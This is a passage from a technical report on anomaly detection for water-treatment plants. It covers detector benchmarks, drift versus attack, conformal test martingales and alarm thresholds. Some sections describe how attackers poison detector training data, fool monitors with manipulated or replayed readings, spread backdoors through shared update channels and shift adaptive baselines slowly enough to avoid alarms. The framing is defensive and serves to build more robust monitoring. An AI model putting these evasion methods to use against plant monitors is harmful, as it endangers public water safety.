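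On SWaT, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings. Three of these four still ranked attacks fairly well, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.85, which is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. GDN's scores for normal readings rose to about 10,000 times their expected size during the test, but most attack readings scored even higher.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first kept the description of normal residuals but replaced the fixed threshold with the 99th percentile of a recent 12-hour window. The second, a guarded update, also recalculated that description every hour from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. To avoid learning from an attack, it skipped the recalculation if more than 20% of the last hour's scores were unusually high. Each table cell gives the share of attack readings flagged, then the share of normal readings flagged.

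| Detector on SWaT | AUC before updating | Fixed threshold | Recent threshold | Guarded update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 93.3%; 79.6% | 16.4%; 10.4% | 35.1%; 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 94.6%; 79.2% | 19.5%; 2.0% | 71.2%; 1.4% |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 93.4%; 78.3% | 1.0%; 2.2% | 7.1%; 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 94.1%; 80.3% | 71.1%; 3.3% | 40.2%; 4.7% |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 68.8%; 1.3% | 16.2%; 0.7% | 5.2%; 1.2% |

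FuSAGNet, which combines a sensor graph with reconstruction and forecasting, benefited most from guarded updates. NSIBF, which combines a neural model of the process with a filter, did better with only a new threshold. GeCo derives explicit process models from normal data. Its original threshold still worked, and updating GeCo cut its AUC from 0.887 to 0.518.

One attack on SWaT lasted about ten hours, long enough to fill most of the 12-hour window and so become part of what counts as normal. The guard only reduces this risk, because it can block updates for at most 24 hours in a row and the threshold keeps moving in the meantime.

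Deciding whether to update matters as much as the method. Shi and colleagues took the median of the hourly median scores and divided it by the value expected if the old description still held. They recommended keeping the description if this ratio was below 3 and considering an update if it was above 10. All eight detector–dataset pairs with ratios below 3 lost AUC when updated, while four of the seven with ratios above 10 improved. On WADI, three detectors gained between 0.20 and 0.34 in AUC. Updating only where the rule recommended it gave an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating.

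The researchers applied the rule retrospectively to complete recordings. In another trial, on a plant that distils in short batches, only five of 17 recommended updates helped. Both a long attack and a change in the plant can raise the scores, so an engineer should look for the cause before approving an update.

Better predictions don't guarantee better detection. A small addition to GDN cut its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27%. The original model caught 67% of attack readings at a 1% false-positive rate. The modified model caught 72% when it used the original model's description of normal residuals, but 50% after the researchers recalculated that description for the new model.

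### Attacks on the detector

A detector trained on plant data is itself a learned component, so the treatment works should hash and attest it, as it does the models that read its gauges.

The training data need protection too, because the detector learns to accept whatever they contain. Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on SWaT after adding attack readings to the supposedly normal data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the original. Adding noise to normal readings had little effect. The table shows F1 with clean training data and the largest drop in any test.

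| Detector | F1 with clean data | Largest drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The nearest-neighbours detector and the local outlier factor compare each reading with the most similar training readings, so a few bad training examples can make them much less effective. Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the training data cut F1 to 0.34 for nearest neighbours, 0.40 for the local outlier factor and 0.44 for the LSTM autoencoder. PCA learns from the overall pattern of the data, and its F1 barely changed, though it missed 31% of attack readings even when trained on clean data.

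These drops probably overstate the danger from a new attack. For most detectors, the researchers randomly split the readings between training and testing, so the added readings came from the same attacks as the test readings. At the 1% level, they added roughly one reading for every 20 seconds of attack in the dataset, so a test reading often had a near-copy in the training data. The study does show that a detector trained on records of an unnoticed attack may miss the same attack next time. Before each retraining, the works should check the new records against its maintenance and incident logs and keep the old detector for comparison.

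Manipulated readings can still fool a detector trained on clean data. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested neural monitors that look for unsafe commands in simulated insulin pumps. In one example, a tiny deliberate change to the input switched the verdict from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with more than 99.9% confidence. Ordinary sensor noise reduced one monitor's F1 score by 37%. Adding hand-written safety rules to the training reduced the number of changed verdicts by up to 54% on average.

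Mustafa and colleagues also found that manipulated readings lowered detection rates on SWaT. A detector trained on such readings reached 95% accuracy on the attack days, but always answering "normal" would score 88%. The researchers had also generated the training examples from the same attacks. An attacker who adapts to the new detector could do better than these tests suggest.

### A test protocol

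The treatment works should divide its records by date. It could train the detector on January to April, set the thresholds on May, and test on June and July, leaving a day's gap between periods so that neighbouring readings don't end up in two different periods. The test months should include filter washes, pump changes and at least one start-up, because otherwise the result applies only to steady running.

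Every comparison should include simple methods such as a limit alarm, a linear forecaster and PCA. These take little effort to set up, and a neural detector that can't beat them isn't worth the extra effort. Neural detectors can differ from one training run to the next, so testers should train each one several times and report all the runs.

An engineer sets every threshold from the May data, based on how many false alarms the operators can handle, and doesn't change it once the test begins. If the detector updates itself in service, it must also do so in the test, by the same rule and using only past data.

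Staged attacks should include constant offsets, frozen sensors, slow drifts, replays and false camera readings, with separate results for each. Staff can add most of these to recorded data without affecting the plant. But recorded data don't show how the controllers would have reacted, so staff should repeat some of the attacks on test equipment.

The test counts an attack as detected if an alarm starts while the attack is under way, with no point adjustment. Some detections will be false alarms that happen to start during an attack. With three false alarms a day at random times, the chance of this is 22% for a two-hour attack. The works should not subtract this chance from the detection rate, but should print the two figures side by side so that readers can compare them.

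For each detected attack, the plant records the delay from the start of the attack to the first alarm and compares it with the time the attack needs to cause damage. The plant should count missed attacks separately, because the average delay for detected attacks can fall when the detector misses the slow, difficult ones.

The works counts false alarms per day over the normal parts of June and July, after applying the station's rules for combining flags into alarms. If false alarms are independent, it needs about 21 days without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one a week. Clustered false alarms would require a longer test.

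## Telling drift from an attack

A detector that passed its tests in July may start raising alarms in November because the plant has changed, because someone is attacking it, or for both reasons. If the drift is harmless, the right response is to update the model or its baseline to fit the new data. But if an attacker produced that data, the same update makes the attack look normal.

### Three kinds of change

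Winter light changes the input images at a tank station because the lower sun makes the gauge board look duller. Water at the 2-metre mark still means 2 metres, and the readings stay accurate if the training images included similar light. Researchers call this kind of change data drift or covariate shift.

Fitting a new tank lining can change the relation between the image and the correct answer, which is known as concept drift. Suppose a contractor takes the gauge board down, fits a lining of the same colour and rehangs the board 20 centimetres too low. A true level of 1.3 metres now reads as 1.5. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls concept drift harder to observe and more damaging than data drift, since the inputs can look the same while the model's answers become wrong. Here the inputs look the same because the PLC runs the pump from the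 readings, so the water still moves between the 1.5 and 3.5 marks and the camera records the same images as before. A monitor that examines only the images cannot find the error. The flow balance also misses it, because it checks changes in level and the offset is constant.

A fouled lens changes the sensor itself. The images blur even though the water, the board and the light have not changed. An input monitor reacts much as it does to winter light, but the remedy is to clean the lens rather than collect new training data.

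Input monitors also raise alarms when the model is working well. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the brightness of fewer than half of the images in a test stream, and a standard monitor quickly raised an alarm. The monitor also raised an alarm on a set of medical spending records, even though the model's stated error ranges became more reliable after the data changed. The survey *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025) attributes many false alarms to detectors that monitor only the data and not the model.

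### Comparing two windows of data

A two-sample test compares a reference window of data with a recent one, and estimates how often a difference this large would occur if both came from the same source. One common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two similar images and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

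Here x and x′ are reference images, and y and y′ are recent ones. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the software shuffles the images between the two windows many times and counts how often the result is at least as large.

The test usually compares features from inside a network rather than raw pixels. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the same test can give different results on different features. For example, features that don't depend on brightness won't reveal a change of lamp.

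Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of these. Tests on windows of images generally detected the change more often as the window grew from 16 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test detected it consistently with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance seldom did. Methods that scored one image at a time were quick, but at a setting that caught 95% of the shifted images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones. The window tests were scored only on shifted windows, so their results don't measure false alarms.

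The published times also exclude the time needed to collect enough images. Neighbouring video frames are too alike for this test, so a station might use one image every 15 minutes, and a window of 64 images would take 16 hours to fill. The reference images should then come from the same hours of the day, because otherwise the test will detect the change from day to night.

### When the correct answers arrive late

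Concept drift shows up in the model's errors, so detecting it requires some correct answers, called labels. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate and signals drift when that rate rises well above its lowest level. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and drops the older part when its average clearly differs from that of the newer part. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a survey of power-grid monitoring, favours ADWIN because its window adapts to the rate of change.

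Suppose technicians measure each tank by hand once a week. A single visit reveals the 20-centimetre error from the rehung board. A 2-centimetre error is much harder to find if the weekly comparisons normally scatter by 2 centimetres, and a CUSUM with a 5σ threshold would take about ten weeks to detect it. Across 200 stations, however, the utility gets about 29 hand measurements a day, so an error common to all stations would soon show. The device should store its images and readings with their times until the hand measurements arrive, so that one taken on Monday and entered on Friday is compared with Monday's reading.

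Some detectors try to avoid labels. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) presents two, which detected drift with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 in a model that located devices from radio signals and 0.80 to 1.00 in one that looked for faulty links. The best classical detector scored up to 0.24 lower. A label-free method still can't detect a change that leaves the inputs as they were, so the water utility needs the pressure sensor or a technician to catch one.

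### Betting against unchanged data

Repeating a window test gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. A daily test at the 1% level would raise three or four false alarms a year at each station. A conformal test martingale limits the probability of raising any false alarm, however long it runs.

The method works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the data have changed. Each new image gets a conformal p-value, which is small if the image looks strange beside the reference images. The gambler chooses a bet ε before seeing p, and the result multiplies the wealth by

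1 + ε(p − 0.5)

A negative ε is a bet on small p-values. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1 and no strategy has an expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. An alarm set to go off when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

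In this invented sequence, ε is always −1 and the images change after the fourth reading:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Multiplier | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| Wealth | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 2.06 | 2.93 |

If later p-values stay at 0.05, the wealth passes 100 at reading 18. The 1% limit applies to each station separately, so 200 stations together could raise two false alarms on average. A threshold of 20,000 keeps the chance of any false alarm in the fleet below 1%, but it delays this alarm by 14 readings.

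The guarantee again requires independent readings from unchanged conditions. With one image a day, taken at noon, those 14 readings would be two weeks.

Standard conformal test martingales add every new image to the reference set. After a change, the set fills with changed images and the evidence of the change fades, which slows detection. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem and avoids it by keeping the reference set fixed. But a fixed set is never a perfect sample of normal data, and its quirks could make evidence build up when nothing has changed. The method corrects for this by reducing the evidence at each step, which also slows detection. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence in the correction, the correction cancels any evidence from a shift that moves the average p-value by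 less than about 0.04.

The second problem is that a long quiet period delays detection. A gambler who kept betting ε = −1 on unchanged data would typically lose about 4% of the wealth per reading and have about 1% left after 100 readings. Practical strategies bet less when they are losing, but the delay still grows. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) reports simulations in which Shaer and colleagues' method took 24 readings to detect an immediate change and 216 to detect the same change after 4,000 normal readings. The paper's remedy is to divide the starting wealth among many gamblers and start one at each reading, so that some have lost nothing when the change comes. After 8,000 clean photographs, this method detected corrupted ones in 51 readings, compared with 245 for the older method.

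Like any other input monitor, a martingale that tracks only inputs can miss changes that make the model less accurate. In one experiment in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), only a small fraction of runs detected a change that cut accuracy by more than 10%. Prinster and colleagues therefore run two martingales in parallel. One tracks the inputs, and the other tracks the model's errors after allowing for mild changes in the inputs. If only the inputs have changed, the change is probably harmless. If only the errors have changed, the relation between input and answer has shifted. An alarm from both suggests that the inputs are too unfamiliar for the model to handle.

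In tests on three datasets, the error martingale detected concept drift after an average of 116 to 190 labelled examples, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked the error rate directly. Even 116 labels would take more than two years to collect at one manual reading a week. The method is more practical at stations with a pressure sensor, which can supply a label for every image.

This division sorts changes by kind and does not distinguish accidents from attacks. For example, an intruder who changes the setting that converts pixels into metres produces errors without unusual inputs, as the rehung gauge board does.

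### Methods small enough for an edge device

A simple martingale stores only its wealth and the reference scores, which take about 4 kilobytes for 1,000 scores. The version by Liu and colleagues needs much more memory, because its use grows with the square of the number of readings. It is suited to a server, or to a device that samples an image every few hours.

MMD compares every pair of images, which is slow for large windows. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) used an approximation that replaces the comparisons with a short list of averages. The approximation led to the same conclusion as the exact calculation for no drift, mild drift and severe drift. An edge device could store the averages for the reference data and discard the images.

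Some systems also retrain on the device. In *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (2022), a drift detector and a small network that retrains itself fit on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a microcontroller board with 264 kilobytes of memory. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes an intrusion detector for network traffic that has 46 kilobytes of weights and uses an estimated 230 kilobytes of memory during training. Either system would be hard to fit in memory alongside an image model.

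Small monitors can also raise false alarms and miss real disturbances. In the simulated walking tasks of *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), CUSUM raised false alarms more than 95% of the time because the prediction error it monitored was never stable. Monitors based on prediction error did not detect disturbances that swung evenly around zero.

### Finding the cause

The utility can do most of the investigation from its office. It should start with the integrity checks and known-answer tests, because a mismatch points to the device immediately.

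An engineer then finds when the scores began to rise and looks for matching entries in the maintenance, software and weather records. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a software update changed the behaviour of an automated parking service, and an alarm followed about ten minutes later, once three different drift detectors had agreed. If the log includes the update time, the likely cause is obvious. A matching entry doesn't rule out an attack, since an intruder may choose to act during maintenance.

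The engineer can also compare similar stations. If stations with the same camera and lamp all show duller images in the same week, winter is a good explanation. If only one does, the engineer should suspect its lens, its lamp or an intruder.

Next, the engineer replays saved images through a trusted copy of the approved model, on a computer the intruder can't reach. If the difference between the copy's readings and those the station sent exceeds the normal variation between devices, the fault is in the device's weights, settings or arithmetic, or in its program for sending readings. If the readings match, the fault is in the images, the gauge board or the approved model itself.

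Replay works only if the station has kept its images. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) recommends storing records for each critical data path so engineers can later study failures the monitors missed. An intruder who controls the device could save images that fit the false readings, so some copies should go directly from the camera to separate storage.

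A manual reading shows whether the reported level is wrong. The technician can also clean the lens, inspect the cable and check the height of the gauge board.

The table shows the evidence to expect. "Device checks" covers the hash, known-answer tests and replay. The last column lists causes that can't be told apart without a site visit or a reliable record of who changed what.

| Cause | Device checks | Input monitor | Similar stations | Manual reading | Indistinguishable from |
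|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter light | Pass | Rises | Same change | Usually agrees | Other harmless seasonal changes |
| Fouled lens | Pass | Rises slowly | Normal | Error grows | Slow alteration of the images |
| Board rehung too low | Pass | Normal | Normal | Constant error | Board moved on purpose |
| Strip taped to the board | Pass | Often jumps | Normal | Error while the strip is there | Accidental obstruction, if nobody saves the images |
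| Old images replayed | Pass | Normal | Normal | Error varies | Camera fault that resends old frames |
| Altered weights or settings | Fail | Normal | Normal | Usually an error | Memory fault or unrecorded change |
| Bad update at every station | Pass | Normal | Same change | Errors everywhere | Honest mistake or sabotage by the supplier |

Kampourakis and colleagues sensibly don't try to classify inconsistencies as harmless or hostile. But they argue that attacks cause persistent deviations that harmless degradation can't explain. Their definition of degradation covers only late or missing data, so it leaves out harmless faults, such as a dirty lens, that also cause persistent deviations.

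If the readings recover after the technician cleans the lens, the dirty lens was the cause. In other cases, the technician may find a board at the wrong height but never learn who moved it.

### When every station has the same fault

Comparing stations reveals any that differ from the rest, so it misses an error they all share. If an update makes all 200 gauge readers read 10 centimetres too high, no station differs from the fleet average. The new hash matches at every station because the utility approved the update. Replay on the trusted copy also gives matching readings if that copy runs the new version.

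An intruder who compromises one site could also tamper with the models at others. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes greenhouses that share what their models learn through a common update channel, so a compromised greenhouse can pass a backdoor to the rest.

The utility can keep a comparison group by leaving 20 randomly chosen stations on the old version for two weeks while the other 180 run the new one. Suppose the average difference between camera and pressure sensor readings has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre across stations. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard deviation of about 0.24 centimetres, so a 1-centimetre error in the new version would stand out. Replaying the same images through both versions is quicker, but it shows only whether they disagree. Neither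 comparison reveals a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared.

### Baselines that follow a slow attack

If the baseline adapts to drift, an attacker can shift it by making small changes over a long time, but a fixed baseline causes more false alarms as the plant changes. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* warns that seasonal changes in a greenhouse can hide an attacker's small changes, but it does not test this threat.

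In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a detector that kept retraining on industrial data from SWaT resisted all ten relevant attacks. But later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported two methods that corrupted such detectors, on both synthetic and real plant data. The earlier resistance evidently depended on the attack method.

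Suppose the utility checks the daily average difference between the camera and pressure sensor readings, and raises an alarm if it moves more than 4 centimetres from the baseline. Sediment shifts the pressure reading, so the difference grows by half a millimetre a day even without an attacker. The table compares five policies, ignoring noise. The second column gives the largest error an attacker could build up in a year through equal daily steps without raising an alarm. The last column shows how long alarms continue after the contractor rehangs the board 20 centimetres too low.

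| Baseline | Hidden error after a year | Effect of sediment | Alarms after the board moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 4 cm | Daily alarms after 80 days | Until someone resets it |
| Average of the last 30 days | 94 cm | No alarms | 24 days |
| The same average, delayed by 30 days | 32 cm | No alarms | 54 days |
| Average of the last 30 days, limited to 5 cm of total change | 9 cm | Daily alarms after 180 days | Until someone resets it |
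| Frozen, reset by an engineer after a manual reading | 4 cm | A visit every 80 days | Until the visit |

The ordinary moving average is dangerous because it lets an attacker add 2.6 millimetres of hidden error a day. After a year, the pump would start with only about 0.6 metres of water in the tank. The moving average would also accept the rehung board as normal if nobody acted on the alarms for 24 days. Delayed updates reduce the hidden error and give staff longer to respond, but the error can still grow without limit. The guarded updates that Shi and colleagues tested have the same weakness.

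*Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), on predicting quality in an ore-processing plant, moves the reference window only after detected drift triggers an update. This prevents the reference from shifting gradually without being noticed. But if updates are automatic, an attacker can still move the reference by causing a detectable change.

Human approval helps only if the engineer has independent evidence. On a screen, an attack that adds half a millimetre a day looks exactly like sediment, and each approval without a manual reading lets the attacker add another 4 centimetres. A limit on total change caps the error without relying on anyone's judgement, however slow the attack is.

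The limited average is probably the best compromise for the tank stations, with a manual reading whenever the limit triggers an alarm. If sediment built up this fast at all 200 stations, they would need about 400 visits a year, compared with about 900 for a frozen baseline. For changes that return each year, such as winter light, the utility can store an approved reference for each season, so the baseline doesn't need to adapt.

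## Setting thresholds that keep false alarms manageable

Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on how many decisions the monitors make each day and how many alarms the operators have time to investigate. An engineer should therefore start with the number of false alarms the operators can handle each day and work back to the threshold.

### What operators can handle

Process plants have struggled with excess alarms for decades. The usual targets come from the US standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. The table condenses a summary in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre.

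| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of new alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Largest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | Under 5 (EEMUA: under 10) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act on it and see the process recover. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that these figures suit large plants with a central control room, and that other sites should adjust them.

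One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 an hour, or 288 a day, as the most an operator can manage over the long term. It explains that the targets rest largely on the experience of the companies that helped write the documents, so they are informed judgements, not experimental results.

Plants can meet the targets, but many don't. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) examined 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals. In normal operation, about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, about a quarter averaged one or two, and roughly two in five averaged more.

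As the alarm rate rises, operators respond correctly and in time less often, and they miss or ignore some alarms, according to another article in Chemical Engineering. It says an operator may cope with ten alarms in ten minutes, but only briefly and only if the alarms are simple. Excess alarms also undermine safety calculations that count the operator's response as a layer of protection. *Demystifying Alarm Management Standards*, a supplier's paper, warns that some plants assume an unrealistic chance that the operator will respond correctly, especially where alarm rates are too high to manage.

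Intruders can take advantage of frequent false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

### Working back from the budget

The 144 alarms a day must include those for every pump failure, power cut and low tank, so only a small share can come from the gauge monitors. Their alarms also take longer to resolve, because someone has to check logs and replay images. If an engineer at the water utility has two hours a day for this work and each alarm takes an hour, the limit is two false alarms a day across all 200 stations.

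With 17.28 million inferences a day across the fleet, a 1% false-positive rate produces 172,800 false alarms a day. To stay within the budget, the utility can allow only one false alarm per 8.64 million inferences, or two a day.

Raising an alarm only after several flags makes this easier. Under Sateesan and Dushku's four-of-six rule, at least four of the last six inferences must be flags. A new alarm then starts when the latest inference is a flag, exactly three of the five before it were flags, and the one before those was not. There are ten ways to arrange three flags among five inferences, so if each inference has an independent probability p of a flag, the probability that a false alarm starts at a given inference is

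10p⁴(1 − p)³

TERMon flagged 1.03% of clean images. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that, at that rate, this rule gives one false alarm per 9.2 million inferences. The table compares it with two other rules.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Highest false-positive rate within the budget | False alarms a day at 1.03% |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 0.00001% | 178,000 |
| Two of the last three | 0.024% | 3,590 |
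| Four of the last six | 1.05% | 1.9 |

The two-of-three rule would need a much stricter threshold. Each of TERMon's limits would have to exclude only about one clean image in 66,000, and its designers had far too few images to find such a limit.

### How many alarms are real

At 1.9 false alarms a day, the utility gets about 690 a year. If an intruder compromises one station a year and the monitor detects it, about one alarm in 690 is real. One compromise a year may be an overestimate, given the lack of confirmed cases.

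Bayes' rule gives the general calculation. Let C mean that a compromise begins at a given station on a given day, and A that an alarm goes off there:

P(C | A) = P(A | C)·P(C) / [P(A | C)·P(C) + P(A | not C)·P(not C)]

The vertical bar means "given". With 200 stations and 365 days, P(C) is 1 in 73,000. P(A | C) is close to 1 for the harmful weight damage in TERMon's tests, because that damage triggers flags on most inferences. P(A | not C) is 1.9 divided by 200, or about 0.94%. The result is 0.145%, or one in 690.

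The base rate, P(C), is so low that the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the number of false alarms. If the monitor caught only 70% of compromises, that share would change little, to one in 980. Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would instead raise it to one in 70. For half of all alarms to be real, the whole fleet could have only one false alarm a year.

People tend to overlook the base rate. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of having the disease, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

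Axelsson then applied the argument to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, each affecting one event. If a detector catches every intrusion and flags one normal event in 100,000, 67% of its alarms are correct. If it flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but thought studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

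The intrusion rate in that example is an assumption, and long attacks complicate the argument. A corrupted model can produce thousands of correct flags in one day, so the share of correct flags could be high even if nearly every separate alarm is false. The utility should therefore count incidents rather than individual flags.

The utility should also count useful alarms unrelated to intruders. If dirty lenses and failing hardware trigger another 100 alarms a year, about one alarm in eight is worth acting on. CISA advises owners to compare expected false positives with the base rate of true positives, and the utility can do this separately for faults and attacks.

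### When flags come in clusters

The figure of 1.9 false alarms a day assumes independent flags, which is unrealistic for video from a fixed camera. In the next table, the false-positive rate stays at 1.03% and only the chance that one flag follows another changes.

| Chance that the next clean image is also a flag | False alarms a day under the four-of-six rule |
|---|---|
| 1.03% (independent) | 1.9 |
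| 10% | 240 |
| 30% | 3,700 |
| 80% | 18,200 |

The percentage of flags is the same in every row, so a test that reports only the false-positive rate can't show whether a monitor is usable.

The utility should instead run recorded images from normal days through the monitor in their original order, apply the exact rule it plans to use, and count the alarms. Sateesan and Dushku recommend testing on ordered clean data before choosing a rule. They also recommend stating a time horizon and a policy for resetting the alarm, because a rule that resets after every alarm can raise hundreds of alarms in one foggy morning.

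The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. In Blakely's tests, the LSTM forecaster produced about one score for every 20 produced by a detector that scored each reading, so it would raise far fewer false alarms a day at the same false-positive rate.

A quiet test doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If false alarms occur at an average rate of λ a day, the probability of seeing none in T days is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

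λ = 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 days without a false alarm at one station, the utility can claim only that the rate is probably below 0.1 a day. If every station had that rate, the fleet would raise 20 false alarms a day, ten times the budget. One false alarm in those 30 days would raise the bound to about 0.16 a day.

To support a fleet total of two false alarms a day, the utility needs 300 station-days without a false alarm, such as 30 days at ten stations. Two days at 150 stations would also give 300 station-days, but the evidence would be much weaker because all the stations might have had good weather. If the test produces alarms, the engineer can estimate the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate by repeatedly drawing whole days at random from the record, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate each time. Drawing whole days keeps each day's clusters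 of alarms intact.

Testing can't confirm a very low false alarm rate in a reasonable time. Showing that the rate is below one a year across the fleet would take about three years without a false alarm.

### Ways to reduce false alarms

It is easy to prevent false alarms by making a monitor too insensitive to detect real problems. In Blakely's plant tests, a simple limit alarm raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate over eight kinds of alteration was zero at the first three severity levels and 11% at the fourth. Each method below therefore needs a check for missed or delayed detections.

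Longer evidence windows delay detection. The hardest harmful weight fault to detect in TERMon's tests has a 93.6% probability of triggering an alarm within twelve inferences under the four-of-six rule, compared with at least 99% under the two-of-three rule. Neither rule can detect an isolated false frame.

Spacing out the images that count towards an alarm reduces the false alarms caused by clusters of false flags. If the station applies the four-of-six rule to one image every ten minutes, and images that far apart are independent, the fleet's false alarms drop to about 1.1 a year, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. If there is still a 10% chance that one flag is followed by another, the fleet gets a false alarm about every two and a half days. Spacing also delays detection. An alarm takes at least 30 minutes from the first flag, and twelve images take about two hours. With the pump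 off, the tank's level falls by 72 centimetres in two hours, which may be acceptable for a full tank but not for one that was already near the 1.5-metre mark.

Grouping combines alarms that probably share a cause. If fog sets off the monitors at 60 stations, the engineer should get one notice listing them all. A tampered station could go unnoticed in that list, so the system should send a separate alarm for any station that is still abnormal after the fog lifts. Grouping should never lower the priority of hash mismatches, since the same mismatch at 60 stations is worse than at one.

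A few sources often produce most of the alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests fixing these first, including alarms that repeatedly switch on and off. A short delay or a gap between the on and off thresholds can often stop the repeated switching. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that researchers should study false positives as closely as true positives. By doing this, the utility might find that a third of its false alarms come from one badly placed lamp.

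Each operating mode can have its own threshold. If most false alarms occur at night, when insects gather around the lamp, the utility can raise the night threshold and leave the daytime one alone. The monitor will then miss some weaker anomalies at night. Each mode also needs its own calibration data, so four modes require about four times as many images. The signal that selects the mode should come from a source an intruder can't control, and a maintenance mode should expire automatically. Otherwise, an intruder could put a station into maintenance mode and leave it there.

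False-discovery-rate control limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags. Suppose each station produces one p-value a day. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/N

It then flags the stations with the k smallest p-values. With 200 stations and q = 10%, the limits for the first four are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015 and 0.002. If the smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0007, 0.0014 and 0.004, the procedure flags three stations.

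The method is good at finding a fault that affects many stations, such as a bad update, because the limit relaxes as more small p-values appear. A single compromised station must meet the strictest limit, 0.0005, and a conformal p-value can't get that low with fewer than 1,999 calibration cases. On a day when nothing is wrong, every flag is false, and the procedure still has a 10% chance of producing at least one if the p-values are independent. With one real compromise a year, there would be about 36 days with false flags, so the guarantee doesn't mean that 90% of a year's flags will be real.

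Ranking alarms by physical consequence puts the urgent ones first, though it doesn't reduce the total number. A tank with 1.6 metres of water that falls by 6 millimetres a minute will be empty in about four and a half hours, while one with 3.2 metres has almost nine. The calculation must use the pressure sensor, because the camera's level reading is in doubt. Low-ranked alarms will wait longer, so an intruder who starts at an unimportant station may have more time to reach the others. The three documents suggest that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms are high priority, either the plant is very unsafe or someone has set the priorities badly.

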